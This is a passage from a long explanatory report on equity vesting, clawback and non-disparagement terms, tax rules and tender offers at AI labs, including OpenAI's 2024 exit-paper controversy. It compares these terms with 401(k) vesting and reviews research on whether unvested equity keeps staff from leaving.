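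California's Labor Code may protect vested equity, because it forbids an employer to take back wages it has paid or to demand a release of claims in return for wages it already owes. *Schachter* helps the employee, since by its reasoning she earns the equity when she meets the last condition. An employer might respond that its contract adds another condition, such as not criticising the company, so she has never fully earned the equity. It might also argue that some forms of equity aren't wages, an argument the Ninth Circuit accepted for stock options in *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999).

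An employee's position under California law is strongest if the company wants to cancel her vested equity because she joined a competitor. Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain anyone from a lawful profession or trade, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a business. It can void a penalty for competing as well as an outright ban. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley Corp.* (1965), the California Supreme Court held invalid a pension term that an employer had used to stop paying a retired worker who took a job with a competitor. Section 16600 doesn't protect an employee who criticises her old employer in an interview, because criticising an employer isn't a profession or trade.

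California also restricts "stay-or-pay" terms, which require workers to pay their employer if they leave. A statute known as AB 692 bans most of these terms in contracts signed since the start of 2026. It allows repayment of a signing bonus if the employer meets several conditions:

- The repayment term is in a separate agreement, and the worker has at least five business days to consult a lawyer.
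- The repayment period lasts no more than two years, and the amount owed falls in proportion to the time worked, without interest.
- The worker can choose to receive the bonus at the end of the period instead, with nothing to repay.
- The worker owes money only after resigning or after a dismissal for misconduct.

Someone who took a $100,000 signing bonus with a two-year term and resigned after 18 months would owe $25,000. The exception covers only payments made at the start of a job. It is much harder for an employer to legally pay existing staff a retention bonus in advance and take it back if they leave. A worker can recover her actual losses or $5,000, whichever is greater.

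California's AB 692 doesn't appear to reach the forfeiture of unvested equity, because the employee pays nothing back. Its effect on vested equity is less clear. The law also bans terms that impose a "penalty, fee, or cost" on a worker when the job ends, and an employee could argue that cancelling her vested shares is a penalty. A company could reply that the legislature was thinking about debts and training fees, and a court may have to decide the question.

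### Delaware, and the choice between the two

Many US companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, and equity agreements often specify Delaware law. Delaware's courts are much more willing to enforce a forfeiture for joining a competitor.

In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), former partners of a financial firm were owed payments spread over the four years after they left. Their agreement let the firm withhold the money if they competed with it, and the firm did so. A lower court applied the reasonableness test used for non-competes and refused to enforce the term. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that the partners remained free to compete and had only failed to meet a condition for being paid. Courts should therefore enforce such a term like any other part of a contract, except in unusual circumstances such as bad faith or an unconscionable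 bargain.

*Cantor Fitzgerald* involved sophisticated partners with a partnership agreement, which left doubt about whether its rule applied in other settings. That December, the Delaware Supreme Court removed most of the doubt in *LKQ v. Rutledge*, holding that the rule applies outside partnerships too. Robert Rutledge was a plant manager at LKQ, a car-parts company, and received RSUs under agreements that penalised him for joining a competitor within nine months of leaving. He joined one within days, and LKQ sued for the proceeds of vested shares he had already sold. The court left room to review a forfeiture so harsh that an unsophisticated employee would have no real choice.

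The argument from freedom to choose is weaker in Rutledge's case than in the partners'. The partners lost payments that the firm had not yet made, while LKQ wanted money back from Rutledge after he had received and sold his shares. An engineer with $600,000 of vested stock is in much the same position as Rutledge, but has more to lose.

Neither case was about speech, but a company that cancelled vested equity over criticism would argue that the same reasoning applies, because the former employee is still free to criticize it and loses only a conditional benefit.

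Section 925 of California's Labor Code partly determines whether Delaware's approach could apply to an engineer in San Francisco. It lets employees who mainly live and work in California void a term their employer required as a condition of the job if the term would deprive them of the protection of California law or send a California dispute out of state. This right does not apply if the employee's own lawyer negotiated the clause on governing law or the place of any lawsuit, so a senior hire with a lawyer may have less protection than a junior hire who signed the standard form.

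Since 2024, California has also declared illegal non-competes unenforceable in the state, wherever the employee signed them. Delaware judges have sometimes accepted California's interest. In *Ascension Insurance Holdings v. Underwood* (2015), the Delaware Court of Chancery applied California law to a California employee's non-compete even though the contract chose Delaware law. Employees who move to Texas or New York after the grant, or who always worked there, have a weaker case for applying California law.

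### How tax law shapes the vesting condition

Under section 83 of the Internal Revenue Code, an employee who receives shares for her work generally owes tax once she can transfer them or they no longer carry a "substantial risk of forfeiture". Shares carry that risk if she must perform substantial future work to keep them. If shares worth $300,000 vest on her first anniversary, she has $300,000 of income that day, even if a lock-up stops her from selling for months and the price falls in the meantime.

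Treasury regulations limit which conditions create a substantial risk of forfeiture. A term that lets the company take back shares only if the employee is dismissed for cause or commits a crime does not create one, and a term against joining a competitor ordinarily doesn't either. A promise not to criticise the company would be even less likely to do so. An employee can therefore owe tax on shares that her contract still allows the company to cancel. If the company later cancels them, she has to seek relief for the tax she paid.

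Section 409A covers deferred compensation more broadly, including many promises to pay later. The company must fix the time of payment in advance, or tie it to one of a few permitted events, such as death, disability or leaving the job. If the plan breaks these rules, the employee owes tax when the pay vests, plus an extra 20% tax and interest, even if the company made the mistake.

Most companies avoid Section 409A's rules by paying soon after vesting. The section exempts pay that arrives within two and a half months after the end of the year in which it vests. Merrill Lynch's awards qualify because the bank pays them within two and a half months after they vest.

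The tax rules also help explain why private companies make RSU vesting depend on a listing or sale of the company as well as on service. If the RSUs vested on service alone and the company delivered the shares, employees would owe tax on stock they couldn't sell.

### A 401(k) match and lab equity compared

The table assumes that the match is in an ordinary 401(k) plan and that the equity falls outside ERISA.

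| | 401(k) match | Equity at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum vesting period | Three years for a cliff, six years for steps | No legal maximum; four years is common |
| Permitted grounds for loss | Mainly leaving before the match vests; a bad-boy clause can reach only what vested sooner than the law required | Whatever the contract names, within the limits of state law |
| Protection after vesting | The employer cannot take back the legal minimum, even for misconduct | Depends on the contract and the state; California restricts penalties for competing, and Delaware generally enforces them |
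| Dismissal to prevent vesting | Section 510 of ERISA forbids it | No equivalent federal rule; the employee needs a claim under the contract or state law |
| Who decides disputes | The plan's administrator first, then usually a federal court | Often the company's board or a committee first, then the arbitrator or court named in the contract |

A 401(k) plan counts an employee's years of service from when she started, with a few exclusions, and applies the total to every contribution, whereas each equity grant usually starts its own vesting period. Once she has three years under a 401(k) cliff schedule, or six under a graded one, she owns all the match she has received so far and every later contribution as soon as it arrives.

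Suppose the engineer with the $1.2 million grant stays, and the company gives her another $400,000 of equity at the end of every year. Each grant vests in equal yearly steps over four years. After four years, her original grant has fully vested, but she still has $1 million unvested: $100,000 from the first of the later grants, $200,000 from the second, $300,000 from the third and all $400,000 of the newest. Each year after that, $400,000 vests and a new grant replaces it, so as long as the company keeps making these grants, she will lose $1 million whenever she resigns.

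An individual equity grant, however, often vests faster than the law requires of a 401(k) match. After one year the engineer owns 25% of her original grant, when she might own none of her match, and she still owns more of the grant after two years. A match on the cliff schedule overtakes the grant at three years, when the match is 100% vested and the grant 75%, but a match on the graded schedule takes two years longer than the grant to vest fully. Grants at companies that have dropped the one-year wait start vesting even sooner.

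A legal cap on vesting periods modelled on the 401(k) rules would therefore change little for her original grant, which already vests within four years. The cap would matter far more if it also counted her total service, because her later grants would vest at once. Neither version of the cap would protect equity that has already vested, and that lack of protection is her main disadvantage compared with a 401(k) saver.

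## Reading the equity terms of a frontier developer

The law mostly leaves the rules for vested equity to the contract between an employee and her AI developer, and the terms are usually spread across several documents. She signs some when she joins, may get others only if she asks, and sees the last ones when she resigns.

| Document | When she gets it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Offer letter and grant agreement | On joining, and with each new grant | Vesting dates, conditions other than service, and references to other documents |
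| Confidentiality agreement | On joining | What she must keep secret after she leaves |
| Equity plan, or the founding documents of the company that issues the equity | Often only on request | Rights to cancel vested equity, buy it back or block its transfer |
| Tender documents | Shortly before a sale | Who may sell, how much and when |
| Exit papers | In her last days | A release of claims, limits on speech, and what happens to vested equity if she doesn't sign |

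A grant is normally subject to the equity plan, so a four-year vesting schedule gives an employee little protection if the plan lets the company cancel vested shares whenever it likes. The words "sole discretion" are worth checking carefully wherever they appear. So is any duty to comply with company policies, because the company can write new policies after the employee has signed.

OpenAI's terms are the best documented. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at the news site Vox, obtained hundreds of pages of them and published the most important ones.

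### The exit papers

Staff who left OpenAI with vested profit units received a letter requiring them to sign a release of claims, a promise not to sue the company, within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". The agreement's non-disparagement clause barred them for life from criticising OpenAI, and they could not acknowledge that the agreement existed.

According to a passage from Piper's first story that Willison reproduced, a former employee could lose all her vested equity by refusing to sign the agreement or by breaking it later. Her equity therefore remained at risk for as long as she held it, even if she signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* adds that signers became personally liable, without limit, for financial or reputational harm they later caused the company.

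Most people signed the papers. The letter allowed 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Vox reviewed the papers expired after seven. One employee asked for another week, but OpenAI required a signature within the original seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

OpenAI offered former employees nothing new for signing; they only got to keep equity that had already vested. That is a legal problem for the company, because a promise generally binds someone only if the other side gives something for it, and letting a person keep her own property isn't usually enough. California's ban on demanding a release in return for wages already owed might also help a former employee, if her units counted as wages. OpenAI could answer that the units had never been hers unconditionally, but it would need an earlier document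 to show that.

### The powers in the founding documents

OpenAI cited the incorporation documents of the holding company that handles its equity, under which a former employee lost her vested units if she did not sign a general release within 60 days. If OpenAI had dismissed her, it could cut her vested units to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". It had the same discretion over who could sell in a tender offer. An employer could not use terms like these to take back the legally protected part of a 401(k) match.

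CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) described a further power in a document related to Aestas, a company OpenAI set up to manage share sales. OpenAI could buy out anyone who had left, at any time, for cash equal to the "Fair Market Value" of their interest.

Some former staff feared that this value could be nothing, because they had reported the fair market value of their units to the US tax authorities as $0 each time they received a grant. The fear was probably exaggerated. A share of future profits can be worth nothing for tax purposes when it is granted and a great deal three years later, and a buyout would ordinarily use the later value. But the fear had some basis, because the clause, as CNBC quoted it, gave no method for calculating the value.

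A forced sale at a fair price can still cost a former employee a lot of money when the company is growing quickly. Investors valued OpenAI at a little over $80 billion in mid-2024. By November 2026 it had reportedly raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about fifteen times as much (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Each holder's gain would be smaller than that because the company issued new equity in between. If OpenAI had bought out a former employee in 2024, she would have received the full value of her units at the time but missed all of that growth.

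### Blocking the sale instead

One former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him different papers, in which it no longer threatened to cancel his units but warned that anyone who did not sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or other chances to sell that the company arranged.

The change mattered more legally than financially. OpenAI could now truthfully say that it had taken nothing, but he might still have been unable to sell the units for years. Removing a cancellation clause leaves most of the threat in place if the company can still choose who sells.

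The exit papers also required sellers to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI". A former employee who had signed everything and kept every promise she knew of could still depend on the company's opinion of her conduct to take part in the next sale.

In OpenAI's tender offers, former staff typically sold months after current staff. In at least two offers, former staff could sell no more than $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Under those limits, an employee with $8 million of vested units could have sold them all in one offer, but after leaving she would have needed four, even if the price stayed the same. OpenAI told staff it would try to hold an offer roughly every year, but at that point it had held only three since mid-2021.

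Former employees who had joined competitors could not take part in the official offer. They sold separately, either to OpenAI or to investors it had approved. OpenAI said the law required it to give all buyers and sellers in an offer the same information, which had once included details of unfinished negotiations with Microsoft. This is a decent reason to exclude competitors' staff, but it does not explain why former employees who had not joined a competitor could sell only a fifth as much as current employees.

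Lawyers disagreed about the separate treatment. One told CNBC that it left a "plausible argument" for a lawsuit, since California is hostile to penalties for joining a competitor. Doug Brayley, a partner at Ropes & Gray, thought OpenAI's approach was aggressive but far from unique, because private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over resales of their equity.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

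Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign the exit agreement and expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly* reported that a former employee had confirmed losing a good deal of money by not signing an exit agreement. He also said that the papers he signed on joining still limited what he could say. Refusing an exit agreement doesn't release anyone from an earlier promise of confidentiality, so an employee considering refusal has reason to reread what she signed when she joined.

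OpenAI later said it had not cancelled anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed. If that is right, Kokotajlo still owned his equity when he described it as lost. He had no way of knowing this when he refused to sign, because the letter and the founding documents both suggested he would lose it.

### Who signed, and who knew

Piper's first story appeared on May 17, 2024. The next day Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and would not do so if someone didn't sign an agreement. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a term about cancelling equity, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

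The documents make this harder to accept. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, signed the letter with the 60-day term. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman signed the incorporation documents on April 10, 2023, and all three signatures on the page were his.

Altman's signature doesn't prove that he had read every clause, and chief executives sign many documents prepared by lawyers. He may also have known that the power existed without knowing that staff were using it to get signatures. But when Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge, the company did not directly answer.

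Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month before the story. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* dates the exit agreements themselves to 2017 or earlier. Both dates may be right, since OpenAI created its profit-making arm only in 2019 and could not have threatened profit units before then.

### What OpenAI did, and what it promised to stop

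On May 23, 2024, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release people from the ones they had signed. In June 2024, it changed its rules on share sales, according to an internal document reported by CNBC (2024).

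| Power over former staff | Did OpenAI use it? | What it promised in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel vested units if they did not sign | It threatened to; it says it never did | Never to cancel vested units |
| Cut vested units to zero after a dismissal | It says it never cancelled any | The same promise |
| Buy them out at fair market value | It denies ever requiring a sale at $0 | Not to enforce the term, and to revise its documents |
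| Bar non-signers from tender offers | It threatened to; it says past offers did not depend on what people had signed | Equal participation, with no reported promise specifically about non-signers |
| Set lower sale limits | Yes, in at least two tender offers | The same limit for everyone |
| Keep staff at competitors out of the official offer | Yes | To treat them like other former staff |

Nobody has publicly identified a former employee whose vested units OpenAI cancelled, but OpenAI did restrict sales of units. Its defence was that it had offered all eligible current and former employees a chance to sell "at the same price". That can be true even when one group can sell five times as much as the other, and months earlier. OpenAI also decided who was eligible.

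The promises also did not cover everyone. OpenAI did not release former staff whose non-disparagement agreements were mutual, meaning that the company had also agreed not to criticise them. Bloomberg reported that a majority of past employees were getting out of their agreements, but it is unclear how many were not, and those still bound may be unable to say so.

Current and former staff have the same limit per person, but former staff still come last when a tender offer attracts too many sellers. If current staff want to sell $6 billion of equity, former staff want to sell $4 billion, and the buyers will take only $7 billion, current staff can sell everything they offered and former staff can sell a quarter.

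OpenAI had sometimes let current employees donate vested equity to charity, with a tax benefit, but CNBC's account of the new policy left it unclear whether former staff could ever do so. CNBC also did not report whether OpenAI had dropped the requirement that sellers comply with company policies as OpenAI determined them.

A promise in an email is also weaker than an amended contract. A former employee could rely on it in court if OpenAI broke it, but she might have to argue about whether it bound the company and what it covered. She would be much safer with a signed amendment that deleted the power. OpenAI said it would revise its documents to remove forced buyouts, but the revised text does not appear to be public. (The exit agreements also led to a 2024 complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities.)

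### How soon equity vests now

Since the scandal, the most visible changes in lab equity have been to the start of the vesting schedule, where competition for staff has pushed companies to be more generous. OpenAI had removed its vesting cliff by the end of 2025. The evidence is good but second-hand, since the Wall Street Journal reported the final change citing unnamed people familiar with it. Bloomberg Law, relaying the report, said Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff about the change.

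Published summaries of xAI's similar change do not make clear whether the company shortened its vesting cliff or abolished it. The difference matters a lot to anyone who leaves within a few months.

The public evidence on Anthropic's equity terms is one former employee's account. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026 after four months, said staff had to stay six months before any stock vested (Mills 2026, *Scoop*). Coxon still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he had not forfeited it by moving to a competitor.

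These differences are worth real money to people who leave early. Take the engineer's invented $1.2 million grant again, and assume that it vests at $25,000 a month once any cliff has passed, with the cliff's months vesting together. This is what she would keep:

| She leaves after | 12-month cliff | Six-month cliff | No cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| 8 months | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
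| 12 months | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |

The vesting cliff has no effect after a year, so removing it does not help an employee who has been at the company for three years and holds several later grants.

Walker gives two reasons why OpenAI could make the change when most start-ups could not. It stood to lose more by missing out on a good researcher than by letting someone leave after six months with a lot of money, and its equity was already much easier to sell than a typical start-up's. He doubts that most start-ups will follow. OpenAI was still spending heavily on equity, with $6 billion of stock-based pay expected in 2025, according to Nusca's summary of the Journal's report.

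An employee with an older grant should check whether a new policy applies to her. A company that ends the vesting cliff for new hires may leave existing agreements unchanged, and her signed agreement normally counts for more than a news report about the policy.

### Recent tender offers

Tender offers at OpenAI have become larger and more frequent. The company had completed at least eight share sales in five years by June 2026, bringing employees more than $9 billion, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information.

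The rules had also loosened by the late 2024 sale. Fortune noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two senior colleagues might be able to sell any OpenAI shares they still owned. The old rules would have barred them from the official offer because they ran a competitor.

In August 2026 news broke of another sale, worth about $7 billion, and this time OpenAI bought the equity itself instead of bringing in outside investors. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) that current and former staff could sell at a price that valued the company at $852 billion. This was the same valuation as in its March funding round, $730 billion plus the $122 billion that investors added.

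The reported $1.25 trillion valuation came three months later and was about 47% higher. At that price, the equity that staff had sold for $7 billion would have been worth roughly $10 billion. The sellers could not have known this, and taking the cash may still have been wise, since most of their wealth was in one company and the price could have fallen. But when the employer is the buyer, a low price benefits the company and the holders who don't sell. Its executives also know more about its prospects than most of the sellers do. An employee considering such a sale should check how old the price is and what the company has told her since it was set.

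A planned share sale can also fall through. In November 2023 OpenAI was about to complete a tender offer that valued it at $86 billion when its board fired Altman. Clark, Holmes and Victor, in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, spoke to three former employees who no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price if it did. Altman returned within days, and OpenAI completed a tender offer the following March. While the dispute lasted, everyone who had planned to sell had a financial interest in how it ended.

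Anthropic has held fewer sales. Its first buyback was in May 2025, and Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026) reports that it completed another offer in April 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion. Staff sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly wanted to buy, possibly because some preferred to wait for a stock-market listing. By mid-June Anthropic had raised money at a $900 billion valuation, so the shares they kept had gained value on paper. A small tender offer therefore doesn't always mean the company has restricted who can sell.

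### From profit units to shares, and from tenders to the market

In 2024, OpenAI promised not to cancel "vested units", but in October 2025 it replaced those profit units with ordinary stock, which raises the question of whether the promise covers the stock. It would be surprising, and very embarrassing, if the company argued that it didn't. A former employee would still do well to get written confirmation that the promise covers her shares.

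She should also read the promise alongside OpenAI's 2025 public notice on transfers, under which selling or pledging equity without the company's consent may invalidate the equity. The holder would lose as much as if OpenAI had cancelled the equity to punish speech, but OpenAI may see no conflict with the promise, since it would be treating the equity as void for a breach of the transfer rules.

A stock-market listing removes much of this leverage. Once holders can sell through a broker, the company no longer chooses who sells, how much or when, though lock-ups and insider-trading rules still restrict sales. Anthropic's staff have gradually been gaining this freedom since its shares began trading in November 2026. SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026, listed in June at $135 a share, so xAI staff whose awards became SpaceX stock can also sell on a public market. OpenAI's staff will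 have to wait until at least 2027 for a public market.

A stock market listing does not by itself remove a clawback clause. If the contract allows, a company could still cancel vested shares held in an account it controls. An employee can reduce that risk by selling her shares and moving the money to her bank, which makes her much harder to threaten. The company can still sue for the proceeds if the contract gives it the right, as the car-parts manager Robert Rutledge found in Delaware.

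Anthropic's listing added Class E shares, which new employees might misunderstand. Under the registration statement, these shares go to employees other than the co-founders. Anthropic describes them as carrying votes on certain limited matters and no economic rights, so they are not pay. An employee who loses them when she leaves loses those votes but no money.

### Terms that remain private

No leak on the scale of OpenAI's seems to have exposed the exit papers of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Their terms could be better or worse than OpenAI's were, and the lack of a scandal is weak evidence either way. OpenAI's provision was in place for five years before the public learned of it, partly because the people who had signed could not talk about it.

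Public companies disclose more of their equity terms, but not all of them. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, generally have to file the equity plans that cover their executives, and Anthropic took on similar duties when it listed. A reader can check those plans for cancellation and repurchase rights without relying on a leak. The companies do not have to publish the letter offering a particular researcher a retention award, an extra grant or bonus meant to stop her from leaving. That letter may contain the harshest terms she ever signs, particularly if the company pays the award in advance.

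Someone who receives such a letter should find out what triggers repayment and whether the amount owed falls the longer she stays. A term that covers any departure is much riskier than one limited to resignation, because the company could dismiss her and then ask for the money back. Tax can also make repayment more expensive. If she received a $1 million bonus and kept $550,000 after tax, a promise to repay the "gross" amount would require her to find another $450,000 and then try to recover the tax. If she works in California, she should also check whether the state's restrictions on stay-or-pay terms make the clause unenforceable.

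## Working out what leaving costs and whether it keeps staff

An employee who is thinking of leaving an AI lab can estimate what it would cost her with a short formula:

Cost of leaving = unvested equity lost + vested equity put at risk − what a new employer replaces

An employee can use her vesting schedule and the current share price to work out how much unvested equity she would lose by leaving. To estimate how much vested equity she could lose, she has to read the clawback terms in her contract and judge how likely the company is to use them. How much of this loss a new employer would make up depends on where she goes next, and it is zero if she leaves without a new job.

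### A $2 million grant

Suppose a safety researcher has a grant worth $2 million that vests monthly over four years, or about $41,667 a month. The table shows her position before tax and before a new employer replaces any of the pay she forfeits.

| When she leaves | Unvested equity she loses | Vested equity she keeps | Total loss if the company also cancels her vested equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 4, with a six-month cliff | $2,000,000 | $0 | $2,000,000 |
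| Month 4, with no cliff | $1,833,333 | $166,667 | $2,000,000 |
| Month 24 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Month 24, after the share price triples | $3,000,000 | $3,000,000 | $6,000,000 |

If she leaves at month four, she loses only $166,667 more with the six-month cliff than without it. The cliff has a bigger effect on whether she waits, because $250,000 vests at once if she stays two more months, compared with $83,333 over those months without a cliff.

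If she leaves at month 24, she keeps $1 million, unless her contract lets the company take it back. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the company would do so, the clawback term adds $100,000 to the expected cost of leaving. She might reasonably count it as more, especially if the equity is most of what she owns, as it was for Daniel Kokotajlo.

If the share price has tripled, every dollar amount in the month-24 calculation triples. She would now lose $3 million of unvested equity by leaving, and a 10% risk of losing her vested equity would have an expected cost of $300,000.

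If a rival offers her a new $2 million grant on the same monthly schedule, with no cliff, it would pay her $1 million over the next two years. At the original share price, that replaces all the unvested equity she gives up, so moving costs her nothing. If the price has tripled, it replaces only a third, and moving costs her $2 million. The vesting schedule is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the growth in the share price since she joined.

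A falling price has the opposite effect. If the price had halved, her unvested equity would be worth $500,000, and she would gain $500,000 by taking the same offer.

### Whether 401(k) vesting keeps people in their jobs

The formula gives the cost of leaving, but people may not respond to that cost. Guillermo Carranza and Aaron Goodman tested whether they do, using records from 401(k) plans that Vanguard administers. Vanguard's *Does 401(k) vesting help retain workers?* (2025) summarises their results.

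In one test, Carranza and Goodman checked whether workers delay quitting until they vest. A worker under a three-year cliff who has been in the job for two years and 11 months has a good reason to wait another month. If workers act on this, quits should be unusually low just before the vesting date and unusually high just after it. But people may also leave around a work anniversary because of a bonus or a missed promotion, so they compared workers in 181 plans that had a three-year cliff with workers in 425 plans where the employer's money vested immediately. Quits followed much the same pattern in both groups, with no significant jump after the cliff. Results were similar for cliffs of other lengths and for graded schedules.

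Employers that choose a long cliff may differ from other employers in ways that affect turnover, so the other test compared people within the same plan. It used 29 plans that credit a year of service to anyone who works more than five months of a calendar year. Someone who starts in July gets credit for that year, but someone who starts in August doesn't. Under a three-year schedule, the July hire owns all her employer's contributions after about two years, while the August hire waits about three.

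Among roughly 114,000 people hired between 2010 and 2022, the August hires were no more likely to stay, which suggests that vesting did not keep people in their jobs. In most versions of the analysis they were slightly less likely to stay, though the difference was generally too small to distinguish from chance.

The most likely explanation is that many workers don't know the rules. In October 2024, Vanguard gave 1,018 people in its plans a definition and an example of a vesting schedule, then asked whether their own plan had one. Only 33% answered correctly. (Guessing yes or no should be right about half the time, so presumably many people said they didn't know.) The academic version of the study names this lack of knowledge as a key mechanism. Carranza's *Working Papers* lists that version as revised in October 2025 and resubmitted to the *Journal of Finance*.

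Employers save a little money from vesting schedules. In 2022, forfeitures came to about 2.5% of employer contributions at plans with a vesting schedule, though at one plan in ten they exceeded 8%. Workers in the lowest-paid fifth were about twice as likely to forfeit money when they left as those in the highest-paid fifth.

These results are strong evidence about 401(k) plans because the study covers many employers over more than a decade and two quite different methods gave the same answer. An employer that uses a three-year cliff to retain staff probably saves a little money without keeping more of them.

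### Whether unvested equity keeps people in their jobs

Studies of company stock have found much larger effects. In *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026) looked for a rise in quits just after vesting dates, much as Carranza and Goodman did, but among ordinary employees with stock options. The quit rate of option holders rose by between 88% and 239% shortly after vesting. If 1% would normally quit in a given month, roughly 1.9% to 3.4% would quit in a month shortly after vesting.

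Gong and colleagues estimate that the options delayed departures by three to five months. The effect was larger for people whose options were worth more, and it appeared only among those who left by choice. Both patterns suggest that people were waiting for the money.

The evidence on executives comes from an accounting change. In December 2004, US accounting rule-makers adopted a standard that made companies count stock options as an expense, including unvested options from earlier years. Companies could avoid the expense on those older options by making them vest early. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018), in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, studied 723 companies that did this. Their chief executives' options vested 19 months sooner on average, and a chief executive who left could keep about $0.8 million more in options, roughly a year's worth of equity pay.

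A company might also speed up vesting as a favour to someone who is already leaving, which could make early vesting appear to cause a departure that would have happened anyway. Jochem and colleagues dealt with this by using the deadline for avoiding the charge, which depended on when a company's financial year ended. Companies whose years ended between June and December had to act in 2005, while those whose years ended between January and May had until 2006. Companies had chosen their year-ends years earlier for unrelated reasons, and turnover in the two groups had been similar before the change.

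Turnover rose first at the companies with the earlier deadline and a year later at the others. The study estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of options that vested early raised voluntary turnover among chief executives from 5% to 21.2%. Among a wider group of top executives, turnover rose from 8.8% to 21.3%.

When one of these companies announced that its chief executive was leaving voluntarily, its shares fell by 1.5% relative to expectations, an average loss of $29 million. Companies that lost executives then raised the remaining executives' pay by 11% relative to similar companies that had lost none.

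The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2015), in an earlier draft, put the rise in turnover among chief executives at 6% to 19%, and noted that previous studies had found no link between unvested equity and turnover. They suggested those studies could not separate the effect of vesting from other factors, such as people who plan to stay choosing companies with long vesting schedules. They also warned that their estimate applies to companies whose decision depended on the deadline, and may not hold for others.

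The draft also describes Angela Ahrendts, who announced in 2013 that she was leaving the fashion company Burberry for Apple. She stayed almost another year, until £8 million of her equity vested. The unvested equity delayed her move but did not prevent it.

Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018), in *The Option to Quit*, found the same pattern in whole workforces. They used workplace-level data to track turnover after companies granted options to large numbers of staff. Such options typically vest within three years. Annual turnover fell by about 2 percentage points in the year of the grant and the two years after it. If a company normally loses 20% of its staff each year and gives options to half its staff, this fall is equivalent to cutting turnover among option holders from 20% to 16%.

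Turnover fell only where the stock market had done well since the grant. When the market had done badly, the unvested options were worth little and employees had less to lose by leaving. This pattern makes it more likely that the options caused the fall.

In the fourth year, when most of the options had probably vested, turnover rose enough to reverse 87% of the earlier reduction. At a company with 1,000 staff, that would mean about 60 fewer departures over three years, followed by about 52 extra in the fourth. The options had mostly delayed departures. The published abstract of *The option to quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) describes a slightly larger rise, equal to the whole of the earlier fall.

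A company can keep delaying these fourth-year departures by granting more equity. Aldatmaz and colleagues note that some companies made several large grants, which would have reduced the year-four departures in their data. AI labs that grant new equity every year may therefore keep staff longer than they would with a single grant, but they bear the cost of each new grant.

Employers act as though equity keeps people. *On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool* (2020) found that when US states adopted a legal doctrine that made it harder for employees to move to rivals, companies cut option grants to executives and ordinary staff, especially if they did a lot of research and had rivals nearby. When states later rejected the doctrine, companies increased the grants again. This is evidence of what employers intended, and they could be wrong about whether the grants keep staff. But the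 finding fits AI companies in California well, since they do a lot of research close to their competitors in a state that voids most non-competes.

### Why the 401(k) results may not apply to AI labs

The employee on $200,000 could lose at most about $18,000 of her match, which a modest pay rise elsewhere would make up for in a year or two. In PLANSPONSOR's *Immediate Vesting Is Better for Recruitment Than Cliff Vesting Is for Retention*, speakers on a retirement-research panel similarly argued that a better-paid job can often outweigh an unvested match. The safety researcher with a $2 million grant, by contrast, stands to lose $1 million after two years, or $3 million if the share price has tripled.

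A lab employee is also much more likely than a 401(k) saver to know what she would lose by leaving. Equity is a large part of a lab's job offer, and candidates compare offers before they sign. If ignorance explains why 401(k) savers don't respond to vesting, there is little reason to expect the same from an employee who checks the value of her shares every week.

The equity studies are therefore a better, though still imperfect, guide to AI labs. Most chief executives have few comparable jobs to move to, while a well-known AI researcher may have several offers. The options in these studies were worth far less than many lab grants. Where labs have dropped their cliffs, equity vests in small regular amounts, so employees may have no single date to wait for. Researchers looking for a jump in quits after vesting might then find none, even if unvested equity was keeping many people in their jobs.

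None of this research tested a threat to cancel vested equity. The formula suggests that such a threat should discourage people from leaving if they believe it, but there are no good estimates of how much.

### When a rival pays the cost

Unvested equity does little to keep an employee whom a rival badly wants to hire, because the rival can offer a grant large enough to replace what the employee would lose. AI companies have been hiring many senior people from each other.

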